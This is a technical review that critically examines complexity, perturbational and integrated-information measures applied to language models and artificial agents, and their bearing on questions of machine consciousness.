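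The target of 0.7 comes from EEG reports on people who are awake, and Ugail and Howard call it a heuristic because nobody has worked out a suitable value for transformers. Their earlier paper, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), makes the choice look even less certain. It introduced the index and tested it mostly on simulated EEG. Simulated wakefulness and conscious engagement had exponents of 0.39 and 0.36 and received nearly the highest possible tuned scores, so the target there must have been close to 0.36. Simulated sleep, with an exponent of 0.81, scored almost zero. With a target near 0.36, GPT-2 would have scored close to zero in every condition, and repetition would have come slightly closer to the target than reasoning.

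The EEG version had a third component, which combined the coupling between slow and fast waves with Lempel-Ziv complexity. The researchers left it out for GPT-2 because estimates of the coupling were too unstable with only 256 tokens. The only test of the index on real EEG used one night's recording from one person. Wakefulness scored highest, a stage of non-REM sleep lowest and REM sleep in between. This is the expected order, but one recording is far less evidence than there is for PCI.

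### Five kinds of text in the same layers

Ugail and Howard recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 of GPT-2-medium. They describe layer 10 as a late stage of processing, although the model has 24 layers. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, above all the layers they recorded.

Information in a transformer passes upwards from layer to layer, so the hidden states in layer 10 depend on the text so far and the weights of the layers up to that point. Damage to higher layers and noisy sampling can affect these states only by changing which tokens the model writes. If an undamaged GPT-2 read the damaged model's text, the recorded activity would be identical. The experiment therefore compares how the same intact layers respond to five kinds of text.

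This helps explain why the model without most of its upper attention heads scored higher (0.444) than the undamaged model (0.196) when the researchers calculated the index from layers 1 and 4 alone. Ugail and Howard say the higher score should not count as an improvement in early processing, and suggest changes in the text as one explanation. The result also contradicts their statement that the reasoning prompts kept the highest score in every set of layers.

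The sampling temperature also differed between conditions. It was 1.0 for the reasoning prompts, 0.7 for repetition and 2.5 for noise. A lower temperature makes text more repetitive whatever the prompt, so the comparison with repetition changes both the prompt and the temperature. The comparison with noise contrasts coherent text with incoherent text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that vocabulary, randomness and regular repetition in the output may each influence the index, and they recommend comparing conditions whose outputs are equally random.

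We also don't know whether GPT-2 repeated anything, because the paper doesn't report a check of the output. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and a plausible continuation of "Please repeat the word 'hello' exactly 256 times" is another instruction or a forum user's reply. GPT-2 does tend to fall into loops at low temperatures, so some trials may have become repetitive for that reason, perhaps with a different phrase from the one in the prompt. A mixture of looping and ordinary text would explain why the scores varied most in this condition, though Ugail and Howard attribute the variation to the choice of repeated words.

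The same doubt applies to the reasoning prompts. A small model asked for a rigorous proof may not write one, and the researchers did not grade the answers. Each kind of prompt also had only ten examples, drawn at random with replacement, so fifteen trials would include about eight different prompts on average. The study may show that the index separates some kinds of text in GPT-2, but it can't show that the index rises with reasoning, because the researchers did not measure whether any reasoning took place.

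### Measuring how far hidden states move

A better test uses reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. On problems with known answers, researchers can compare the internal activity that produces correct answers with the activity that produces incorrect ones.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026) did this in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. Their score, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), uses two distances for each token and layer:

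time change = distance from the previous token's hidden state in the same layer

layer change = distance from the same token's hidden state in the layer below

At each token, StALT takes a weighted average of the time changes over all layers. A layer's weight is proportional to exp(layer change), so layers that change the hidden state more get more weight. StALT then averages these values over all the tokens the model writes.

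Suppose a model has three layers with layer changes of 5, 6 and 10 and time changes of 20, 30 and 50. The weights are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976, and the result is 49.4, close to the third layer's time change of 50. Real models seem to behave similarly. Furuya and Tanimura varied how strongly the weights favour large layer changes, from counting only the largest one to spreading the weight much more evenly. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of competition maths problems, accuracy was the same to four decimal places over almost this whole range. In practice, then, StALT is the average length of the hidden state's steps in whichever layer transforms it most.

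StALT differs from the complexity measures in earlier sections. If a model's hidden state jumped back and forth between the same two distant points, StALT would be high, but Lempel-Ziv complexity, effective rank and intrinsic dimension would all be low. StALT also depends on the size of the activations, which binarisation discards. When Furuya and Tanimura replaced the distances with a measure of direction alone, the results for the Qwen3 models were much worse, often with the wrong sign.

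### StALT and simpler predictors

The tests covered five reasoning models and two ordinary ones. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). MMLU-Pro was split into STEM subjects (science, technology and maths) and others, such as law and history.

Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In each table cell, the first number is for StALT and the second is for plain output confidence, meaning how certain the model's next-token predictions were.

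| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, other | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (reasoning) | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
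| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.49 |

In the reasoning models, StALT did better than confidence in 20 of the 25 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. Its advantage was largest on maths and STEM questions and mostly disappeared on the other MMLU-Pro subjects. In the two ordinary models, StALT was close to chance and usually no better than confidence. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialises in maths, so training on maths alone does not seem to produce this advantage.

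Token count was a stronger baseline, since reasoning models tend to write less when they get a problem right. In the three Qwen3 models, StALT beat token count in nine of fifteen comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. In SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, token count scored higher on every set of questions, by as much as 0.73 to 0.53 for gpt-oss-20b on the STEM subjects of MMLU-Pro. Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern behind StALT in a Qwen3 model, which may be why StALT works best in that family.

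StALT still predicted correctness when Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 were grouped by length, so it doesn't only measure length. But it may partly measure how difficult the problem is. Models usually solve easy problems and fail on hard ones, so anything that differs between easy and hard problems will predict correctness, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. One reason to suspect this is that StALT had an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 using only the first quarter of the tokens, compared with 0.78 using the whole answer. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, as Herrmann and colleagues did for PHi loss, would remove differences in difficulty.

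### Changing the need for reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning a model had to do, mostly using Qwen3-4B and maths problems with whole-number answers. StALT was lowest in the base model, which has had no training in reasoning. It was higher in the trained model with "thinking mode" off, and highest with thinking mode on. Accuracy rose in the same order.

They then gave the model part or all of a worked solution written by another model. Accuracy rose, but StALT fell among both the correct and the incorrect answers. StALT also fell when they trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the same problems, while accuracy improved slightly. They conclude that StALT tracks internal reasoning, which the model needs less of when it is given the solution or has memorized it.

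On GPQA-Diamond, however, turning on thinking mode lowered StALT back to the base model's level, even though answers became nearly three times as long and accuracy improved substantially. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer answers contain many tokens that only recall facts, and that these dilute the average over all tokens. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

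Their interpretation fits almost any outcome. They take a high score on a correct answer as a sign that the model reasoned well, and a low score as a sign that it recalled the answer, copied it or mixed facts into its reasoning. To test the claim, researchers would need to predict for each task whether correct answers will score high or low, using a separate estimate of how much reasoning the task requires. Artificial problems with a known number of steps could provide that estimate.

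### Reasoning in few dimensions

Other researchers look for signs of good reasoning in how little of the available space the hidden states use. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, studied four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model answer general questions and recorded the newest hidden state at every token. In each layer, these states form a trajectory through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of the trajectories fell from the early to the later layers, often to below ten.

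A low dimension was not enough to identify a good model, as some models with more compressed trajectories did no better on reasoning tests, or even worse. Ma and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, information volume, which grows when the hidden states vary strongly in many directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the trajectory's main axes and d is the number of units in the layer, their formula amounts to

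information volume = ½ Σ ln(1 + d × λₖ)

They combined the two quantities in a "reasoning health" score:

health = ln(vocabulary dimension) × information volume / exp(0.1 × trajectory dimension)

The vocabulary dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the vectors that the model assigns to its vocabulary tokens, before any layer processes them. The last term penalises trajectories that spread out. For instance, raising the trajectory dimension from 5 to 10 divides the score by 1.65.

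In a healthy model, trajectories therefore have a low local dimension but still vary widely. A trajectory can do both, because a curved path has an intrinsic dimension of 1 no matter how many directions it bends in.

The ranking of models by health agreed closely with their ranking on published reasoning tests, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every test. Ma and colleagues took the test results from public leaderboards and did not use them to calculate the health score. But larger models generally do better on such tests, and information volume also tends to increase with model size. A wider layer has a larger d and, if the answer is long enough, more terms in the sum. Ranking the models by size alone might therefore match the leaderboards nearly as well. Ma and colleagues compared the full score with versions that left out components, but not with the number of parameters.

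One of their control experiments cannot have worked as described. They shuffled the order of the tokens in each recorded trajectory and recalculated both quantities, and they report that their controls did not reproduce the stable, compact trajectories. But neither quantity depends on the order of the points, so shuffling should have left both unchanged. The other controls, which used weakly structured prompts and shortened trajectories, could in principle have made a difference.

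In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) used the low dimensionality of hidden states to train a model to solve maths problems through a few internal steps instead of writing out its working. They first found the main directions in the hidden states of a "teacher" model that did write out its working. They then trained a "student" so that its few internal states had the same average and pattern of variation along those directions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the student's average accuracy over three sets of problems was 62.9 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the best earlier method tested on this model and 64.0 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps.

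This suggests that a few directions contain much of what a student needs from the teacher's activity, but it doesn't show that using few directions improves reasoning. Low-dimensional activity is common in language models generally, as Solgi and colleagues note when reviewing earlier work, so it cannot by itself be a sign of reasoning. They also cite another group's stronger proposal that correct reasoning stays within a low-dimensional region and that errors arise when the model leaves it.

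### Two models with the same accuracy

*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on 500 problems from GSM8K. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both solved 61 per cent of the problems, but activation entropy was 0.169 for the smaller model and 0.090 for the larger one.

To calculate activation entropy, the researchers took up to 10,000 activations from a layer and rescaled them so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. They sorted the values into 50 bins of equal width, calculated the entropy of the bin frequencies and divided it by its maximum, log₂ 50. They interpret a low value as compression and think the smaller model's higher value reflects more diffuse activity.

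Because of the rescaling, a few extreme activations could also explain the larger model's lower score, even if the rest of its activity were as varied as the smaller model's. Suppose 10,000 activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1. If one of them changes to 99, the range becomes fifty times as large, all the others fall into a single bin, and the entropy drops to almost 0. The measure also pools all units together, so it cannot detect whether they vary independently or in unison.

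These two models differ greatly in entropy but not in accuracy, although two models are too few to establish how entropy relates to accuracy. The results for individual problems are more informative. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between activation entropy and a correct answer was −0.06, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.18). Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 58.5 to 68.5 per cent but hardly changed its entropy (0.089 to 0.084).

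The paper's main claim concerns stability, the similarity between a model's activations in two runs on the same problem. Only 56 of the 305 correct answers had stable activations, and Sahoo and colleagues call the other 249 lucky guesses. They also call 44 wrong answers with stable activations silent failures. But these figures imply that 56 per cent of the stable answers were correct, compared with 62 per cent of the unstable ones. Stability was no better than entropy as a sign of a good answer, so there is little reason to call the correct answers with unstable activations lucky.

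Another of their results is inconsistent. They report a correlation of −0.21 between correctness and a combined "fidelity" score, but average fidelity was 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for incorrect ones. The correlation must be positive if correct answers have the higher average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Their entropy result is consistent, since a correlation of −0.06 over 500 problems gives a p-value of about 0.18.

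### Is higher or lower complexity better?

Ugail and Howard, like Furuya and Tanimura, interpret more dynamic activity as a sign of better processing. By contrast, Ma and colleagues look for compression, as long as enough variation remains, and Sahoo and colleagues associate the larger model's low entropy with more structured reasoning. The two groups of papers could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a high score is good.

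Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the scores measure different things. StALT measures the length of steps, while intrinsic dimension counts directions, so a model could take long steps along a path with few dimensions and be consistent with both groups' findings.

Another difference is that Ma and colleagues compared whole models, whereas Furuya and Tanimura compared answers within a model. A pattern across models need not hold within any of them. For example, larger models might use fewer dimensions and solve more problems, even if each model's correct answers use more dimensions than its incorrect ones. Both groups would then have described their data correctly, but neither result would justify a general rule.

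Only the comparisons between answers show whether a score tracks correctness. The GPT-2 experiment separates kinds of text, and the leaderboard rankings concern how good a model is overall. StALT distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the Qwen3 models, did so less well in the other two reasoning models, and performed close to chance in the ordinary ones. Sahoo and colleagues found no such relationship for activation entropy, but they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which StALT also did poorly, so their null result may reflect the choice of model as much as the choice of measure. PHi loss and its successor gave conflicting signs when researchers used them to pick correct solutions.

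No study here calculated StALT, intrinsic dimension and effective rank for the same answers, though a fairly simple experiment could. A reasoning model could attempt several hundred problems twenty times each, and only the problems with both correct and incorrect attempts would be kept. All the scores could then be compared between correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, cut to the same number of tokens. Recording hidden states would be worthwhile only if a score predicted correctness better than both output confidence and the length of the full answer.

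## Does perturbing a network and compressing its response work outside the brain?

The scores for artificial networks so far describe undisturbed activity, whereas the perturbational complexity index (PCI) describes the brain's response to a pulse. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains that the pulse matters because similar activity can occur in conscious and unconscious people, and only a disturbance shows how activity spreads through the system and comes back together. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) proposed a perturb-and-compress measure to connect PCI with integrated information theory. The method should be easier to apply to an artificial network than to a brain, because a researcher can disturb any unit and record all of them, but few people have tried it.

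### Agents in a small room

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents that move around a simulated room made of squares. In the main task, an agent briefly receives two cues, a colour and a type of object. It must remember both while moving around, then report the colour and later the object, all within 32 steps. The agents learned by imitating a program that always gave the right action.

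The complexity test compared three designs. The feedforward agent has no memory and chooses each action from its current input. The recurrent agent adds 64 units whose activity carries over from one step to the next. The workspace agent also has a store with four slots of 16 numbers each, and the part of the network that chooses the action reads all four. This design follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

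Phua added a pulse of noise to the workspace, recorded its states afterwards, turned them into zeros and ones, and compressed them. The score, which Phua calls PCI-A, is based on the compressed size. The reported values are below 1, so Phua presumably divided the size by something, but did not specify what. If more integrated systems respond in more complex ways, the workspace agent should score highest. It scored lowest across 20 networks per design, each trained from a different random start.

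| Agent | PCI-A (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The gap between the recurrent and workspace agents is more than twenty standard deviations, so it is not due to chance. Phua presents the result as a warning against applying PCI-style measures to engineered systems, not as evidence against PCI or integrated information theory in brains.

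### What did the pulse disturb?

The paper describes pulsing the workspace and recording its activity, but two of the three agents have no workspace. It does not specify where Phua applied the pulse in those agents or which units Phua recorded. In a separate noise experiment, Phua disturbed the recurrent units of another agent without a workspace, and may have done the same to the recurrent agent here. The feedforward agent has no comparable units to disturb.

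A feedforward agent computes its activity from scratch at every step, so a pulse affects only one step unless it changes the agent's action and therefore what the agent sees next. This agent scored highest even though it is the least able to respond to a pulse. It would also rank last under integrated information theory, according to which feedforward networks do not integrate information (Bari, 2021, *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated Information Theory*). The most likely explanation for its high score is that PCI-A mostly measured the agent's ordinary activity, which varies as the agent moves and its view changes.

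In the original index, averaging and a significance test protect against this by leaving only what *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) calls the brain's deterministic response. Phua's description of PCI-A includes binarisation and compression, but not averaging or a significance test.

An artificial network allows an even stricter method. A researcher can run it twice from the same starting point with the same inputs, once with the pulse and once without, and subtract the second recording from the first to get the exact response to the pulse. For the feedforward agent, that response would be zero from the second step onward.

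### A store that holds its contents

The workspace agent's score could also be low simply because its store changes little. Phua notes that the agent rarely writes cues to the store and that the four slots seldom fill up during an episode. Between writes, the contents stay the same. Suppose the store holds the same 64 irregular bits for 30 steps, giving a string of 1,920 bits. The first 64 bits split into about 15 phrases, and one more phrase covers all the repeats, so the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity is below 0.1. A pulse hardly changes the complexity, because the store also keeps the noise that the pulse adds.

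Another passage in the paper implies that the agent writes at every step. The store would then fill after four steps, and every later write would overwrite the same slot. The other three quarters of the store would still stay constant and compress well. On either reading, the low score could reflect how the store works rather than how integrated the agent is.

It is also unclear whether the workspace agent is more integrated. As Phua describes the design, the recurrent units write to the slots and the slots feed into the choice of action, but the slots do not influence one another. Phua uses an index based on the similarity of the slots to measure how widely the workspace shares information. Four equally similar slots give 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67, and two slots always give 1 − 1² = 0. The measured values were 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, so the index could reflect little more than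 the number of slots.

### Phua's explanations

Phua suggests three reasons for the reversed order, which could all apply at once. The workspace may make activity redundant, because many units depend on the same shared state. It may pull activity back toward a few stable patterns, so disturbances fade. Or the other agents may score high because they are failing at the task, which makes their activity disordered.

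The explanation based on failure has the most support. Phua sent the cues only to the workspace, so the other two agents lacked the information needed to answer correctly. In the memory task, the feedforward and recurrent agents chose the right action on 16.1 and 15.2 per cent of steps, close to the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. The workspace agent chose correctly on 90.7 per cent. The test therefore compared an agent that could do the task with two that could not. Phua also states that networks had to match the program they imitated on more than 95 per cent of steps to enter the analysis, but agents performing near chance could hardly have met that condition.

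Another of Phua's results fits less well with the idea that disturbances fade. Noise only 4 per cent as large as the workspace's typical activations reduced the workspace agent's correct reports from 100 to 75 per cent. Phua attributes this to the noise going straight to the choice of action, unfiltered. The noise might still fade over later steps, but the paper does not show this. Redundancy would be easy to check by calculating the effective rank of each agent's activity, which Phua does not report for these three agents.

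A fairer experiment would give all the agents the cues, record the same number of units in each, and compare only agents that solve the task.

### Correct minus incorrect trials

Failure can raise the raw score, so Phua also subtracted each agent's PCI-A on incorrect trials from its PCI-A on correct trials. A positive difference means that responses are more complex when the agent succeeds. Phua calls this comparison a practical control, not a prediction of integrated information theory.

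Phua used the PCI-A difference to help predict how much an agent's accuracy drops under conditions unlike those in training. The similarity index alone explained about 15 per cent of the variation in this drop, and adding the PCI-A difference raised this to about 17 per cent. That gain is negligible, because any added variable improves the fit to the data at hand, and with 80 networks a column of random numbers would add about one percentage point on average. Higher values of these measures also went with larger drops in accuracy, so even if the effect is real, higher values would indicate fragility.

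The calculation needs incorrect trials as well as correct ones. In this experiment, the workspace agent's reports were all correct when no noise was added, so there were no incorrect trials to subtract. Phua does not explain how the analysis dealt with this.

### Recurrent networks and the edge of chaos

*Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness* (Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled test. All the networks had a single layer of 198 recurrent units and received an image of a handwritten digit one row at a time. The researchers varied the gain, which sets the typical strength of the random connections before training. A small disturbance dies out at low gain but grows above a critical gain, where the network is chaotic.

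They used PCIst, a variant of PCI that does not use Lempel-Ziv complexity. It finds the main directions of the response and measures how the response moves between states over time, compared with the activity before the pulse. PCIst rose with the gain, peaked at or just before the edge of chaos, and then fell sharply. It was therefore low for both orderly and chaotic networks, whereas plain Lempel-Ziv complexity would not be low for both. The comparison with earlier activity probably lowers the score in chaotic networks, because their activity is already so varied that a response hardly stands out.

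But this curve came from untrained networks. They had random connections and could not recognise digits, yet some scored near the maximum. A high PCIst means a network can respond in varied ways, whether or not it does anything useful. Networks slightly beyond the edge of chaos, where PCIst had already begun to fall, were still highly accurate after training and learned faster than more stable ones.

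Mastrovito and colleagues associate high PCIst with "rich learning", by which they mean training that substantially reorganises a network's activity around its task. They measure it by how much the network changes, not by how elaborately it processes a particular input. Networks that learned in this way ended up with low-dimensional activity. As the gain increased beyond the edge of chaos, dimensionality kept rising while PCIst fell.

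Work on models of the brain also suggests that responses depend on the type of dynamics. In their simulated brain, Breyton and colleagues found that the same dynamical regime could produce both complex responses to a pulse and complex activity at rest. In *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, Du and Huang (2025) fitted recurrent networks to recordings from 128 electrodes on one monkey's brain. They then gave every unit the same tiny push and measured the change in average activity. The change was smaller in networks fitted to recordings under anaesthesia, which were also more chaotic. This agrees with the fall in PCIst, but Du and Huang measured the size of the response, not its complexity.

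Researchers have also applied the method to living tissue outside the body. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* measured the complexity of both resting activity and activity evoked by stimulation in networks of neurons grown in a dish. A culture cannot report an experience, so researchers have nothing to calibrate its score against.

### Attempts with language models

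No published test seems to perturb a language model and compress its response as PCI does. Attempts to apply integrated information theory to language models have not produced a sound estimate of Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information.

*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) describes calculating Φ as impractical for large systems, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units. The paper instead calculates "intrinsic information" for each token the model writes and uses it as a reward in training. The token stands in for the state of the whole system, so the score describes the model's output, not its internal activity. The score also covers only one of the two features that the paper considers essential to consciousness, the power to cause effects within the system. It leaves out integration, which means that the system cannot be split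 into independent parts. The paper adds that having these features would not imply that a model is conscious.

Other attempts apply the formulas to sequences of hidden states, or remove single attention heads from GPT-2 and use the change in prediction error as a substitute for Φ. A sequence of hidden states only shows which states followed one another in some texts, whereas the theory requires the probabilities of what would follow every possible state, including those that never occur. Removing a head shows how much the predictions depend on it, but they could depend on it heavily even in a network without any integration.

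A PCI-style test of a transformer would face a problem that does not arise in the brain. Suppose a researcher adds a pulse to one token's hidden state after layer 10 of a 32-layer model while the model reads a fixed text. Information passes only to higher layers and later tokens, so the pulse can change layers 11 to 32 but never the first ten. A pulse after layer 30 could change only two layers. The architecture therefore makes much of the response table zero, and the score depends heavily on where the researcher applies the pulse. If the model is generating text, the pulse can reach the lower layers only by changing that text, as with the damage in Ugail and Howard's experiment.

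### Six measures of integrated information

A direct measure of integration might avoid the problems of PCI-A, but the candidate measures give different results. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six of them.

Whole-minus-sum integrated information starts with the mutual information between a system's past and present, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. It then subtracts the same quantity for each part on its own:

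φ = I(past; present) − Σ I(past of part; present of part)

Stochastic interaction uses uncertainty instead. It adds up the uncertainty about each part's past, given that part's present, and subtracts the uncertainty about the whole system's past, given its present:

φ̃ = Σ H(past of part | present of part) − H(past | present)

The two formulas give the same result if all states of the system are equally likely, but can differ otherwise. Two units that are each 0 or 1 half of the time are enough to show this.

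| How the two units behave | φ (bits) | φ̃ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's previous value | 2 | 2 |
| Each keeps its own value | 0 | 0 |
| Both start with the same value and keep it | −1 | 0 |
| Both take the result of the same new coin toss at each step | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, each unit carries the same bit about the past. The subtraction counts this bit twice, so φ is negative. In the last row, neither unit influences the other, but φ̃ is positive because both units receive the same noise. A researcher who used φ̃ on an artificial network could mistake noise in a shared input for integration.

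Of the other four measures, one is based on synergy, the information about the future that the parts provide only in combination. The second measures how much less accurately the past can be inferred from the present after the system is split. The third is the distance between the system and the most similar system with disconnected parts. The fourth, causal density, is the average flow of information from one unit to another.

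Mediano and colleagues applied all six measures to simulated networks of eight noisy units, varying the pattern and strength of the connections and how much of their noise the units shared. Each measure requires dividing the system into parts, but the original definitions divide it differently. To keep this from making the measures disagree, the researchers always searched the 35 ways of splitting eight units into two groups of four for the split with the weakest link between the groups.

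No two measures agreed consistently across the analyses, and only some seemed to reflect both integration and independence among the units. The networks were tiny and followed simple, known rules, so there is little reason to expect better agreement in a model with thousands of units per layer. A study that reports the integrated information of a language model has to justify its choice of measure, because another might give the opposite result.

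In *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and four others object to calling such measures approximations of Φ. For one quantity to approximate another, both must be clearly defined, and there must be a limit to how far apart they can be. They argue that Φ is not clearly defined for real physical systems, because it requires the probabilities of the next state given only the present one. In a brain, as scientists usually describe it, what happens next also depends on earlier states. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, so the measures in use, including PCI, are only proxies.

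### From a score to consciousness

Phua states that none of the three agents is conscious, although all of them scored above the human cutoff of 0.31 and the feedforward agent scored higher than any healthy, awake person in the original PCI study. Researchers may be tempted to read a high score in a machine as a sign of consciousness because of PCI's record with patients.

PCI-A differs from PCI, and even an exact copy of PCI would have no known cutoff for a machine, because the human cutoff depends on people's reports. We have reason to think other people's reports reflect experiences like our own, but a language model learns from human text and can produce such reports whether or not it experiences anything. A higher value also does not necessarily mean more consciousness. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* interprets 0 as complete integration and 1 as complete segregation or randomness,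 with normal wakefulness in between.

Researchers could extend the test gradually. The review *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, quoted in Maddyness, recommends starting with difficult human cases, such as infants and patients with disorders of consciousness, then moving to animals, artificial intelligence and lab-grown neural tissue. This is reasonable as long as each new case resembles those already tested. Infants have a human cortex and other mammals have a similar one, but a transformer has none, so extending the test to transformers requires a theory of why PCI works in people.

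Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, which includes what the system would do in states it never enters. Activity matters, according to the theory, only because it determines the current state. The theory concerns physical systems, so the relevant causal structure would be that of the computer chips, and the activations a researcher records would be at most indirect evidence.

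A network can have a very high Φ even when its activity is constant. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies a ring of units that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each unit becomes 1 if there is an odd number of ones among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, and 0 otherwise. Mayeux proves that a ring of twenty units has a Φ of more than 26 million when all the units are 1. Since three is odd, every unit then stays at 1 forever, and the recorded activity would be a string of ones, with almost the lowest Lempel-Ziv complexity possible.

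Flipping one unit reveals more than only watching the ring. Three units differ from the undisturbed ring after one step, three after two steps and five after three. This is a good argument for disturbing a system, though measuring a few responses would still be far from calculating Φ.

Critics reject the theory over such examples because a ring that never changes seems unlikely to be conscious. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar case, a large grid of inactive logic gates, and reply that a high Φ need not mean a lot of consciousness in the ordinary sense. In their view, the grid would have only an empty experience that never develops. They also distinguish a strong version of the theory, which identifies consciousness with the theory's mathematical quantities in every system, from a weak version, which looks for measures that correlate with consciousness in particular experiments. PCI's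 success supports the weak version, but that version gives no reason to expect the same correlation in a machine.

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, such as making information available for reasoning, memory and report. For them, a complexity score would matter only if it tracked whether a machine performs the relevant functions. They point out that a recurrent network running for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a larger feedforward network with the same outputs. Under integrated information theory, the recurrent network could count as conscious and the feedforward one not. Functionalists consider this arbitrary, but defenders of the theory reply that behaviour does not make a system conscious.

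Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give an example of a functional assessment in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They discuss a report by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, on a group of representations in the model's middle layers that it can put into words, and they find several close similarities to the human global workspace. The comparison is based on what these representations do for the model, so how well the activity compresses would not affect it.

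Phua's workspace agent completed both reports in 99.5 per cent of episodes when the workspace had four slots, in 28.1 per cent when it had two, and in none when there was no workspace. The workspace clearly makes information available, though it had to, because Phua gave the cues no other route. Few people would call 64 stored numbers conscious for doing this, so functionalists still have to say which functions are enough for consciousness.

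In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that many theories of both kinds fail because they are either unfalsifiable or trivial, and proposes that consciousness requires continual learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so on this view a complexity score for its activations would be irrelevant to whether it is conscious.

Neither integrated information theory nor its rival, global workspace theory, would rank Phua's three agents as PCI-A did. Integrated information theory rules out the feedforward agent, which scored highest, and global workspace theory favours the workspace agent, which scored lowest.

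## Which features of artificial networks undermine the measures, and which controls reveal it?

EEG researchers place electrodes in standard positions, measure time in seconds and record signals of roughly similar strength from everyone. Researchers who study artificial networks have no such common standards. Some features of a network can raise or lower its complexity score without changing what the network does with its input. These effects are easier to detect in a network than in a brain because a researcher can rerun the network and change its weights.

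### The choice of axes

Suppose two units both take the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on for thousands of time steps. Plotted against each other, their values move back and forth along a diagonal line. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the first axis lies along this line, the first new unit alternates between 1.41 and −1.41 and the second stays at 0.

With thresholds at the median, the original units give the string 11001100… and the rotated ones give 11011101… (if a value equal to the threshold counts as 1). The strings differ, but each has four phrases, so the score is still the same. But real activations contain rounding errors. An error of one part in ten million is too small to push either original unit across its threshold. In the rotated second unit, only these errors vary, and the median may turn them into random ones and zeros in roughly equal numbers. Half of the bits are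 then random, and the normalised complexity rises from almost 0 to about 0.5.

Rotation can also lower the score. If each unit follows its own coin, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails, the normalised complexity is 1. After the same rotation, "heads, heads" and "heads, tails" both become 11, and the complexity drops to 0.75.

Rotation does not change effective rank, but it can if the researcher standardises the columns afterwards. In the first example, standardising makes the silent unit's rounding errors as large as the other unit's variation, which raises the effective rank from 1 to 2.

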